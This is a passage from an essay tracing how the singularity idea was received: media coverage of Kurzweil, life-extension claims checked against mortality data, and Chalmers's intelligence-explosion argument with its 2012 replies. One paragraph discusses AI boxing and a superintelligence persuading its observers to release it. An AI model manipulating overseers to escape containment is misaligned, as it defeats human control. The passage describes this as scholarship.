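In June 2010 Ashlee Vance wrote a long article about the singularity for the Sunday business section of *The New York Times*. It focused on Kurzweil, Singularity University and the rich people around them. It reported that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and to bring back his dead father. One supporter of the Singularity Institute, who had not yet read the whole article, searched it for the Institute's name and Yudkowsky's and found neither.

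Vance also quoted sceptics. Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, thought the singularity would serve the rich. The physicist Jonathan Huebner held that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. He calculated the rate by dividing the number of innovations or patents by population. That rate can fall while the total number of inventions is still rising, so his result does not directly contradict Kurzweil's graphs.

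In *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, Horgan called the article an "enormous puff piece" and said Huebner was as kooky as Kurzweil. He argued that the singularity did not deserve respect just because clever people believed in it, since clever people also believe in reincarnation.

Kurzweil had written that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper layers of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained very little from it.

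Kurzweil's figure limits how much information the genome contains. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also depends on the cells that read the genome and on years of experience. Horgan was right that the number is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to reverse-engineer. But slow progress in medicine is weak evidence about AI. The chatbots of the 2020s learned from huge amounts of text, and their makers did not need a working copy of a brain.

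In January 2011, the American radio network NPR aired Martin Kaste's report "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", which featured people at the Singularity Institute who thought advanced AI might end human life. The title echoes I. J. Good's phrase "the last invention".

A month later Lev Grossman's article in Time (2011) returned to Kurzweil. It opens with Kurzweil as a teenager on a television game show in 1965, playing piano music composed by a computer he had built. Grossman wrote that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" but a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth. He also visited the 2010 Summit and compared its atmosphere to a mixture of Davos and a UFO convention.

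MIRI's web page dates this cover story to 2010, but the article went online on 10 February 2011, and the Foresight Institute gives the cover date as 21 February. MIRI probably confused the year of publication with the year of the Summit that Grossman attended. The page also describes the article as coverage of the Summit, though it was mainly a profile of Kurzweil.

The headline on the contents page of Time was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". In Kurzweil's book, 2045 is the date of a huge increase in machine intelligence, not of human immortality. Grossman connected the two in his article, explaining that Kurzweil hoped to stay alive until superintelligent machines could deal with ageing.

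The best-developed objection Grossman reported came from the biologist Dennis Bray, who had spoken at the Summit. Bray argued that living cells differ from electronic circuits in the enormous number of states they can adopt, because chemical changes to proteins can occur in many combinations. A protein with 20 sites that can each be modified or not has more than a million possible forms. Cells can therefore store a great deal about their past, and a model that treats each neuron as a simple switch may leave out most of what matters.

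Kurzweil challenged biologists to name any mechanism in the brain that software could not model or match. He said his critics were underestimating exponential growth more than they were overestimating the brain's complexity. This is a fair reply to the objection that a simulation would need too much computing power. It does not help if researchers don't know which details to simulate, because that knowledge may not double every two years. Bray's argument also has a gap, since the complexity of cells does not prove that intelligence needs all of it.

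### Whose singularity the public heard about

The table compares the eight works. The entries are rough judgements, except for the word counts. A dash means the subject was not a main one.

| Work | Main sense of "singularity" | Date | Longevity | AI risk | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Intelligence explosion | Disputed | Much, mostly hostile | Little | Zorpette, Horgan, Nordmann, Jones |
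| *Transcendent Man*, 2009 | Accelerating change | 2029 for human-level machines | Much | Some | Gershenfeld, Kelly |
| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2010 | Accelerating change | 2045 in the book | Some | Some | McKibben, Joy, Kapor |
| *Plug & Pray*, 2010 | Machines equal to people | – | – | Some | Weizenbaum |
| *The New York Times*, 2010 | Accelerating change | Within decades | Much | – | Huebner, Orlowski |
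| NPR, 2011 | Intelligence explosion | – | – | Main subject | – |
| Time, 2011 | Both, mixed | 2045 | About 690 words | About 100 words | Bray |
| *The Singularity*, 2012 | Several | Disputed | Some | Some | McKibben |

Kurzweil was the central figure in four of these works, shared the lead in *Plug & Pray* and was the main target in *IEEE Spectrum*. But journalists who wanted a definition of the singularity often used Good's rather than his. Grossman quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, then relied on Kurzweil for the graphs, the date and the promise of a longer life. Grossman's quotation, like the epigraph in Kurzweil's book, leaves out Good's proviso about keeping the machine under control.

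The word counts for *Time* compare the continuous passage on life extension with the one paragraph about what an advanced AI might do to people. Grossman gave the Institute's work on Friendly AI one sentence. In the next paragraph, Kurzweil argues that a ban on dangerous technology would need a totalitarian government and would drive research underground. Including that paragraph brings the total on risk to about 190 words, little more than a quarter of the length of the life extension passage.

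Kurzweil was easier to write about than the Institute's arguments, so journalists may have focused on him without having judged those arguments poor. His story included his father's death, a regimen of up to 200 pills a day and a specific year for the singularity, and he was available for interviews because he had films to promote. Yudkowsky and his colleagues warned of an abstract danger and gave no date for it. *Time* continued the longevity theme in 2013 with a cover about Google's attempt to solve death.

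Summaries could change the message again. TIME's cover was about people becoming immortal, but within days The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* had reduced Grossman's article to five predictions and warned readers that their species might be obsolete by 2045.

### What the audience figures measure

Felicia Ptolemy reported that *Transcendent Man* reached the top 20 of all films on iTunes in its first week and was the second most popular documentary there for 13 weeks. She also reported that more than 100,000 people rated it on Netflix within 90 days, but she did not give the total number of copies sold or the money earned. In August 2011 over 500 American cinemas showed a live discussion with Kurzweil and guests including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

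Some of these figures are less impressive than they sound. The trailer for the live event made 40 million "impressions" on 15,000 screens over four weeks, or about 95 per screen per day, and the people who saw it had come to watch something else. DVD sales on Amazon rose by 800 per cent on the day of the event, but if Amazon usually sold ten copies a day, that would mean only 90 copies. The only comparable evidence for Wolens's film is that it played at the 1,400-seat Castro Theatre in San Francisco.

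The Netflix figure is the best evidence that the film reached well beyond the Summit audience, since even 100,000 people is more than a hundred times the attendance at a typical Summit. The number of ratings doesn't show whether viewers liked the film, because a rating can be as low as one star. Many may have enjoyed Kurzweil as a character without believing his predictions about 2045, just as Rennie was moved by the story of Kurzweil's father and still thought the science flimsy.

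*Time*'s circulation is even harder to interpret. Most copies went to subscribers, who had paid before they knew what would be on the cover, and the same issue had articles about the protests in Egypt and the year's best film performances.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci made a stronger claim than such figures support. He held that belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading had become ubiquitous in Western public discussion of AI, and named *IEEE Spectrum* among the publications that had helped spread it. He may well be right about how often the ideas came up. But if he had the magazine's 2008 special report in mind, many of its readers met those ideas in articles that urged readers to reject them.

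## Radical life extension and the mortality data

Only 8 of the 126 Summit talks counted earlier were about longevity, yet the hope of living much longer became the part of singularity thinking that the public knew best. Kurzweil was promoting the idea in health books before the first Summit, and *Time*'s 2011 cover brought it to millions of readers. The idea is also one of the easier parts of singularity thinking to check, because Kurzweil attached dates to it and governments publish death rates every year.

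### Pills and a father's papers

Kurzweil and Terry Grossman, a doctor, published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* in 2004. They planned to use existing medicine to stay alive until better medicine arrived. They expected this soon because they believed that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A sceptic picked out this claim in *Hope Springs Eternal*, published in Scientific American.

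Kurzweil followed his own advice. According to Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of unproven treatments, he explained in the book why he took 250 pills a day and spent one day a week at a clinic for intravenous vitamins, acupuncture, and chelation, which removes metals from the blood. He was down to 150 pills a day when *Rolling Stone* profiled him in *When Humans & Machines Merge* (Kushner, 2009). He and Grossman also sold supplements as Ray and Terry's Longevity Products, so he had a financial as well as a personal interest in life extension. His health cannot show whether the pills work, because nobody knows how he would have fared without them.

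The pair's next book, *Transcend*, contained much ordinary advice. A 2009 review in *Publishers Weekly* found its guidance on exercise, green tea and low-calorie cooking practical, whether or not people would have the tools to live forever within two decades.

Kurzweil's hope of building a replica of his father went well beyond medicine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he conceded the replica would arguably not be his father, but held that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive. If Kurzweil died too early, he would leave instructions for future machines to scan his frozen body. At the 2009 Summit, Chalmers speculated about a similar process, in which an AI would rebuild a person from the information left behind. Even a perfect replica might comfort a son without extending his father's life.

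### Patrons and companies

Thiel paid for research on ageing as well as AI. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million, mostly in matching funds, to the Methuselah Foundation, a charity co-founded by Aubrey de Grey. MIRI's list of contributors shows less than half that sum in total from the Thiel Foundation, though a pledge of matching funds may not be paid in full.

Google announced Calico in September 2013 and chose Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, to run it. *Time* asked on its cover that month whether Google could solve death. Calico's work was laboratory research on the biology of ageing, which does not depend on belief in a singularity.

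Diamandis turned the hope of radical life extension into a business for wealthy customers. With the geneticist Craig Venter and the surgeon Robert Hariri, he founded Human Longevity, which sequenced customers' genes and scanned their bodies for early signs of disease. He later co-founded Fountain Life, whose clinics sell similar tests to members. These tests may find a tumour sooner, but they do not slow ageing.

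### De Grey's "Methuselarity"

De Grey advised the Singularity Institute, as he explained in *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007). At the New York Summit in 2009, he compared the singularity with what his friend Paul Hynek had named the "Methuselarity", and he repeated the talk at another conference a few months later.

In the repeated talk, de Grey described ageing as damage the body does to itself in the course of staying alive. He argued that doctors who treat the diseases of old age step in too late, because the damage keeps building up, and that biologists who want to slow the damage would have to alter the body's chemistry, which they understand too poorly. He proposed leaving that chemistry alone and repairing the damage every so often. His example was the 50-year-old Volkswagen Beetle, which lasted longer than it was built to because its owners loved it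 enough to keep repairing it.

De Grey expected the first repairs to give a middle-aged person about 30 extra years. Some kinds of damage would escape treatment and eventually kill the patient. But the patient wouldn't need more treatment for 15 or 20 years, and by then researchers might be able to repair half of the kinds of damage they had missed. The patient would leave the second treatment biologically younger than after the first. De Grey used the term "longevity escape velocity" for the rate of medical progress needed to keep this going, and the Methuselarity is the moment when medicine reaches that rate.

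De Grey thought that machines would improve faster and faster before and after a singularity, but that progress in medicine could slow after the Methuselarity. Each advance could repair a smaller share of the remaining kinds of damage, a third and then a quarter, and people would still stay ahead of aging. He supported this with a simulation and the history of aircraft, which improved steadily once somebody had flown. The car comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mechanic can replace any worn part of a Beetle, but nobody can replace a brain and keep the same person.

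He also thought that once ageing no longer killed people, they would want protection from accidents, asteroids and eventually exploding stars, and that superhuman machines would help provide it. He said nothing about the danger such machines might pose, which was the main worry of the Institute he advised.

### The arithmetic of escape velocity

At longevity escape velocity, medicine adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year they live, so their remaining life expectancy rises as they age. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) compares ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet engine, which delays the landing and, with enough thrust, carries the person upwards.

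How fast medicine must improve depends on how quickly death rates rise with age. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year grows by about 10 per cent with each year of age. To offset this increase, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year. The table gives the example of a woman of 70 whose risk of dying this year is 2 per cent.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Her risk at 70 | At 80 | At 90 |
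|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 per cent | 2.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 10 per cent | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

If her risk stayed at 2 per cent, she would live another 50 years on average. Someone who benefited earlier in life would gain far more. Half of all people would reach the age of 1,992 if Swiss death rates stayed at their level for 20-year-olds throughout life, according to *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. At the rates for 110-year-olds, half would die within a year. This is why de Grey could claim that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The calculation assumes that medicine can hold the risk down forever, but the Swiss figures come from a paper whose main argument is that mutations in the body's cells limit lifespan.

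Life expectancy at birth is a different measure. It is the average number of years a baby would live if one year's death rates at every age never changed. For 160 years, the figure for women in whichever country had the highest rose by about three months a year, according to a 2002 finding quoted in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026).

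A gain of three months a year may look like a quarter of escape velocity. *The Methuselarity*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, used a slightly lower figure, one year gained in every five, and concluded that medicine was achieving 20 per cent of what was needed. That would be roughly right if death rates were falling equally fast at all ages, since 2 per cent is a fifth of 10 per cent.

But much of the historical gain came from saving children. Preventing one more infant death in every thousand births adds about a month to life expectancy at birth and nothing to the remaining life of a 60-year-old. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured the sources of the gain for Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938. Each year's babies lived about half a year longer on average than those born the year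 before. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer deaths before age five, and only about a fifth from lower death rates after 60.

Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, so subtracting a person's age from it underestimates how many more years they can expect to live. In a country where life expectancy at birth is 80, an 80-year-old still has several years left on average.

### The forecasts against the death rates

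Kurzweil told Kushner in 2009 that in 15 years he would be in his mid-seventies but "biologically 40", and that the world would then reach a tipping point. Scientists have not agreed on a test of biological age, but no treatment that existed by 2024 could have lowered anyone's biological age by 35 years.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expected people to reach longevity escape velocity by 2030 and suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be alive, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). His own summary, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, gives a range of 2029 to 2035 and limits the prediction to people who are diligent about their health. He was less cautious at a festival in Texas in 2024, where he answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years.

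| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Olshansky | Life expectancy levels off at about 85 | No date | Gains slower, not over |
| 2004 | De Grey | Middle-aged mice live three times their remaining lifespan, given about $100 million a year | 2014 | Not achieved; money never came |
| 2004 | De Grey | Effective rejuvenation of people | 2029 at the earliest, perhaps 2104 | Open |
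| 2009 | Kurzweil | He is biologically 40 | 2024 | Failed |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | Diligent people reach escape velocity | 2029 to 2035 | Open |

In 2009, Kurzweil predicted that the tipping point was 15 years away. When he wrote the new book, he put it about five years away, at least five years later than his 2009 prediction.

The best-known evidence against such forecasts comes from S. Jay Olshansky, who studies populations at the University of Illinois Chicago. In 1990 he and his colleagues expected life expectancy to level off at about 88 years for women and 82 for men, he explained in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*. In 2024 they published a test of that forecast using data from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years since 1990, according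 to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. The pace had fallen from about 2.5 years per decade to 1.5, Mental Floss reported.

Olshansky's group concluded that radical life extension was implausible in this century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* explains that by "radical" they meant a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, far less than Kurzweil needs. Even in Hong Kong, they expected only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

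Andrade and colleagues tracked mortality by year of birth instead of using one calendar year's death rates. For people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries, they forecast that life expectancy would rise by 0.22 to 0.29 years with each successive birth year, compared with 0.46 years for those born from 1900 to 1938. On the older trend, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but no group reaches that average in the new forecasts. The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. When the researchers tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, one method underestimated life expectancy by 2.4 years on average. A more accurate method still forecast a slowdown, and most of the slowdown comes from child mortality that has already been recorded.

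Bonnet and colleagues give a more hopeful picture of the regions with the highest life expectancy. Across 450 regions of western Europe, men's average annual gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 just before the pandemic, and women's fell from 72 to 35. In the leading regions, though, life expectancy still rose by 96 days a year for men and 48 for women in the 2010s. These gains are evidence against a fixed ceiling close to present levels, but they offer little support for escape velocity, since 96 days is only about a quarter of a year.

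US life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, but *The US life expectancy rebound* (Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2026) found that death rates from most causes had only returned to about their 2019 levels. Between 1990 and 2016, American men gained 4.5 years of life expectancy and women gained 2.4, but about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's were years in poor health, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*.

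### Treatments that do not yet exist

These figures cannot rule out escape velocity, because they describe people who had no treatment for ageing itself. De Grey expected slow gains to give way to indefinite life "just like that" once the first repairs worked. Olshansky partly agrees, having called the present limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and wants more research on slowing ageing. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, also argued for ambitious research.

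If past death rates are no guide, Kurzweil has to show that particular treatments are likely to work. He told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted 200 million. A protein's shape can help chemists design a drug, but they can't tell from it whether the drug will make old people live longer. AI may greatly shorten the search for a drug, but researchers would still have to give it to people and wait, and little time remains before 2029.

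Animal results are encouraging. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that biologists nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene, and extended the remaining lives of aged animals by partly resetting old cells to a younger state. But worms live for only weeks and differ greatly from people. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and colleagues doubted that anyone could reset cells throughout the body without serious side effects.

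Early human trials of drugs that target ageing have disappointed. In 2019 the company resTORbio reported that a drug meant to strengthen old people's immune systems had failed to prevent respiratory illness. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology reported that a drug meant to clear worn-out cells from arthritic knees worked no better than a placebo. These trials tested two drugs against particular illnesses, so they provide little evidence about repairing the whole body. But no trial has yet shown that a treatment lengthens human life by slowing or reversing ageing.

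In 2023 Diamandis's X Prize Foundation set a more modest test, announcing prizes worth $101 million for a treatment that restores at least ten years' worth of lost muscle, brain and immune function in older people. A winning treatment would be the first good evidence for the kind of repair de Grey described, though it would not prove that people had reached escape velocity.

### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

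Kushner reported that some of Kurzweil's colleagues privately found it suspicious that the singularity would come just in time to save him. In 2007, Kevin Kelly had named the general form of this suspicion the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive around the end of their own lives.

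In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether predictions of when AI would match human abilities cluster around the forecaster's expected year of death. They used a database of 95 such predictions compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of that date. If predictions were spread evenly over 50 years, 20 per cent would fall within a given ten-year window, so the result gives no sign of clustering.

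The test does not rule out the looser suspicion that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive in time to save them from death. Someone who expects to live another 40 years and predicts AI in 20 fits this pattern but counts as evidence against the law. Armstrong and Sotala found many predictions that put AI 16 to 25 years away, when most forecasters under 60 could expect to still be alive.

The suspicion fits Kurzweil's 2029 date better than his 2045 date. He will be 81 in 2029, close to the age that a 61-year-old American man could expect to reach when Kushner met him. He would be 97 in 2045, so he would probably need life extension before then to see the singularity he predicts.

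Armstrong and Sotala had also concluded from the database that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether an expert had made each prediction, when it showed whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

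This error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which did not depend on who was classed as an expert. The repeated entries may affect it slightly, since the 55 predictions may come from fewer than 55 people. When Armstrong reclassified the forecasters, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. People who choose to work on human-level AI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do, regardless of how they feel about death.

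### Longevity and attention to AI risk

The longevity theme brought the Singularity Institute useful allies, including de Grey and, in part, Thiel, but it did less to attract longevity enthusiasts as a group. Before the first Summit, the blogger behind Fight Aging! wrote that the event's focus on AI had little direct relevance to life extension in the near future, though he thought AI would matter a great deal later.

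Reporters often focused on immortality. In *Popular Mechanics*, Glenn Derene introduced the 2009 Summit's subject as a "techno-futurist rapture" in which people would become immortal by uploading their minds. He addressed the danger with a joke about unplugging the computer and hitting it with a baseball bat, according to the extracts in *Singularity Summit 2009*. *Popular Science* took Anna Salamon's warning about machines with different goals more seriously. Kushner also discussed dangers, mostly from tiny self-replicating robots, but he described Kurzweil as the host of the Summit and quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calling the singularity "a new religion". The association with longevity probably made the singularity better known and made warnings about AI easier to dismiss.

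The prospect of radical life extension also gave people a reason to want AI quickly, as Thiel already did. De Grey put the deaths from ageing at 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year. If AI would end ageing as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean that many more deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

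## Philosophy papers on the singularity after 2010

Whether speeding up AI development would save lives or end them depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Few academics had written about this question before 2009. The philosopher David Chalmers then set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as three numbered premises, so that anyone who disagreed could identify the step they rejected. His first critics mostly passed over the most important assumption, which another philosopher, David Thorstad, examined at length in 2024.

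### What AI researchers thought in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel study on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, a speaker at the first Summit. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute.

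The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the comparison was limited. The biologists had paused some of their research after a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over machines. They named Kurzweil as the main source of the utopian view. Some panellists felt outsiders had created a sense of urgency, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's book and forthcoming film as examples. The group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and direct attention to nearer-term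 problems. Other groups discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

This is good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort" without giving any. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to find out how likely the various kinds were, which suggests that the panel had not worked out the likelihood in detail.

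About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reported that many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. The earlier scepticism therefore seems to have come largely from slow progress.

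### From a Summit talk to a journal article

Chalmers was already well known for his work on consciousness. He had become interested in the intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory, and at first thought the idea was his own. In 1996 he argued that such an explosion was possible in a discussion with Rodney Brooks on Australian television. A year later he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website.

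The Singularity Institute's invitation to speak in New York in 2009 led Chalmers to think through the idea of a singularity. He went on to speak at several universities and at West Point. Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) advertises a version he gave that May. The written version, Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. People connected with the Summits, including Hofstadter, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, commented on drafts.

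At the Summit, Chalmers had proposed raising AI inside a sealed simulation. In the paper, he called a perfectly sealed one impossible, or at least pointless. People would have to observe the machines to learn anything from them, and a superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could probably persuade its observers to let it out. He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, provided that people told the machines as little as possible about the outside world.

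### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
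3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level, before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much more cautious than Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

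Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. It may be a circumstance, such as nuclear war or an energy shortage, or a motive, such as a decision to ban the research. Chalmers excluded other obstacles to a singularity from the definition, because including them all would have made his conclusion almost trivial.

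He thought motives were the most likely obstacle. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might block AI because of the danger, they agreed it would not, since a foreign power might then build it first.

He offered two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in enough detail, and that the copy would be intelligent. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so philosophers who deny that a machine could understand anything can still accept the argument. A machine that merely acted like a superintelligence would still transform the world.

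The second premise depends on how people first build AI. They need what Chalmers called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot get a genius by doing it better. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a perfect copy is no cleverer than the original. A program or a learning method can usually be improved. Chalmers expected the first AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

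The third premise is I. J. Good's idea that a machine cleverer than its designers could design one cleverer still. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, and the best machine engineers can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, then the best machine it can design will be 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

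### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers recognised that the gains might instead diminish, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5. The table shows how much difference this makes from a starting level of 1. In the middle row, the gains shrink more slowly.

| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 25 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.61 | 2.59 | 10.8 | None |
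| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.45 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

With steady gains, the machines would pass 100 times the starting level, a threshold Chalmers suggested for superintelligence, in the 49th generation. If the gain halves each time, they never get much beyond the level of the fifth generation. The middle row has no ceiling, but reaching 10.8 would take more than ten billion generations, so in practice it is hardly better than the last row.

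All three rows are compatible with the first two premises, because in each one people build AI and then something better. The example tests only the third premise, in particular the proportionality thesis. Someone could agree with Chalmers that machines will outdo every human and still expect no intelligence explosion.

He defended the thesis briefly. He thought a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As an example, he suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it resulted in a computer rather than "nothing of importance".

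His second defence was that machines might get faster even if they stopped getting cleverer. Yudkowsky had imagined machines that needed two years of work, as they experienced time, to double their own speed. By an ordinary clock, the first doubling would take two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the infinite series would end within four years. The laws of physics would eventually stop the doubling, but perhaps not until the machines were far faster than people.

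Chalmers showed that the argument can work even for readers who distrust the notion of general intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and some connection between that ability and the ones people care about. He thought this connection was more plausible for science than for happiness.

### Uploading

Later in the paper, Chalmers asked whether people could join the machines by uploading their minds. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person would behave as before, so consciousness would have to vanish with a single neuron, fade without the person noticing, or stay, and he found the last much the most plausible. He was less sure that the upload would be the same person. If a computer copies Dave's brain without damaging it, Dave seems to be the one who still has the body, and it is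 hard to see how destroying that body could turn the copy into him. But Dave also seems to survive if surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months, and it is hard to see why doing this faster should kill him. Chalmers did not resolve this conflict. He would have been happy to upload gradually but would have hesitated to do it all at once. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about the similar case of teleportation, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

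### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited replies and published 26. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, a psychiatrist, Robin Hanson, and Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) judged that about four of the commentaries considered a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Because the contributors were invited, the count is weak evidence of what philosophers or scientists in general think.

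Chalmers hoped that numbering his premises would make critics say which one they rejected. This only partly worked. He found that only three of the seven firm sceptics addressed his arguments in detail. He also wrote the final reply, and most of the objections below are based on his summaries.

Arkady Plotnitsky, who worked in cultural studies, attacked the first premise by arguing that the brain may be too complex to copy before long, and the evolution of intelligence too complex to repeat. Chalmers allowed a century to simulate brain cells and their connections, a second for any other structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The reply works because his timetable is so long, so it would not help someone who expected a singularity in 2045.

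Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who both took the danger of superintelligence very seriously, found a subtler problem with the argument from evolution, and it weakened the first premise more than its opponents' objections had. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the beings who wondered about it would all live on that planet. People therefore cannot infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers thought the intelligence of octopuses, which evolved separately, was some evidence that it does. But he took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the argument from copying the brain.

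The AI researcher Igor Aleksander questioned the step to AI+, arguing that people could not design something more intelligent than themselves without complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers answered that learning and artificial evolution might produce AI+ without that knowledge. The later history of machine learning supports his answer, because engineers have trained very capable systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

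Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected to the third premise using essentially the case in the bottom row of the table. He pointed out that if each increase is much smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least as large as a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. This answers McDermott's charge that the logic is faulty, but it does not show that machines could always take another step of that size, which Chalmers accepted was the real issue.

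The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepted the premises for the sake of argument and looked for a defeater. He argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist and to run many simulations of people, then we are probably simulated ourselves, and our creators would presumably destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would run unobserved, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, so the creators would have little to fear from them. In any case, his conclusion applied only if no defeater intervened.

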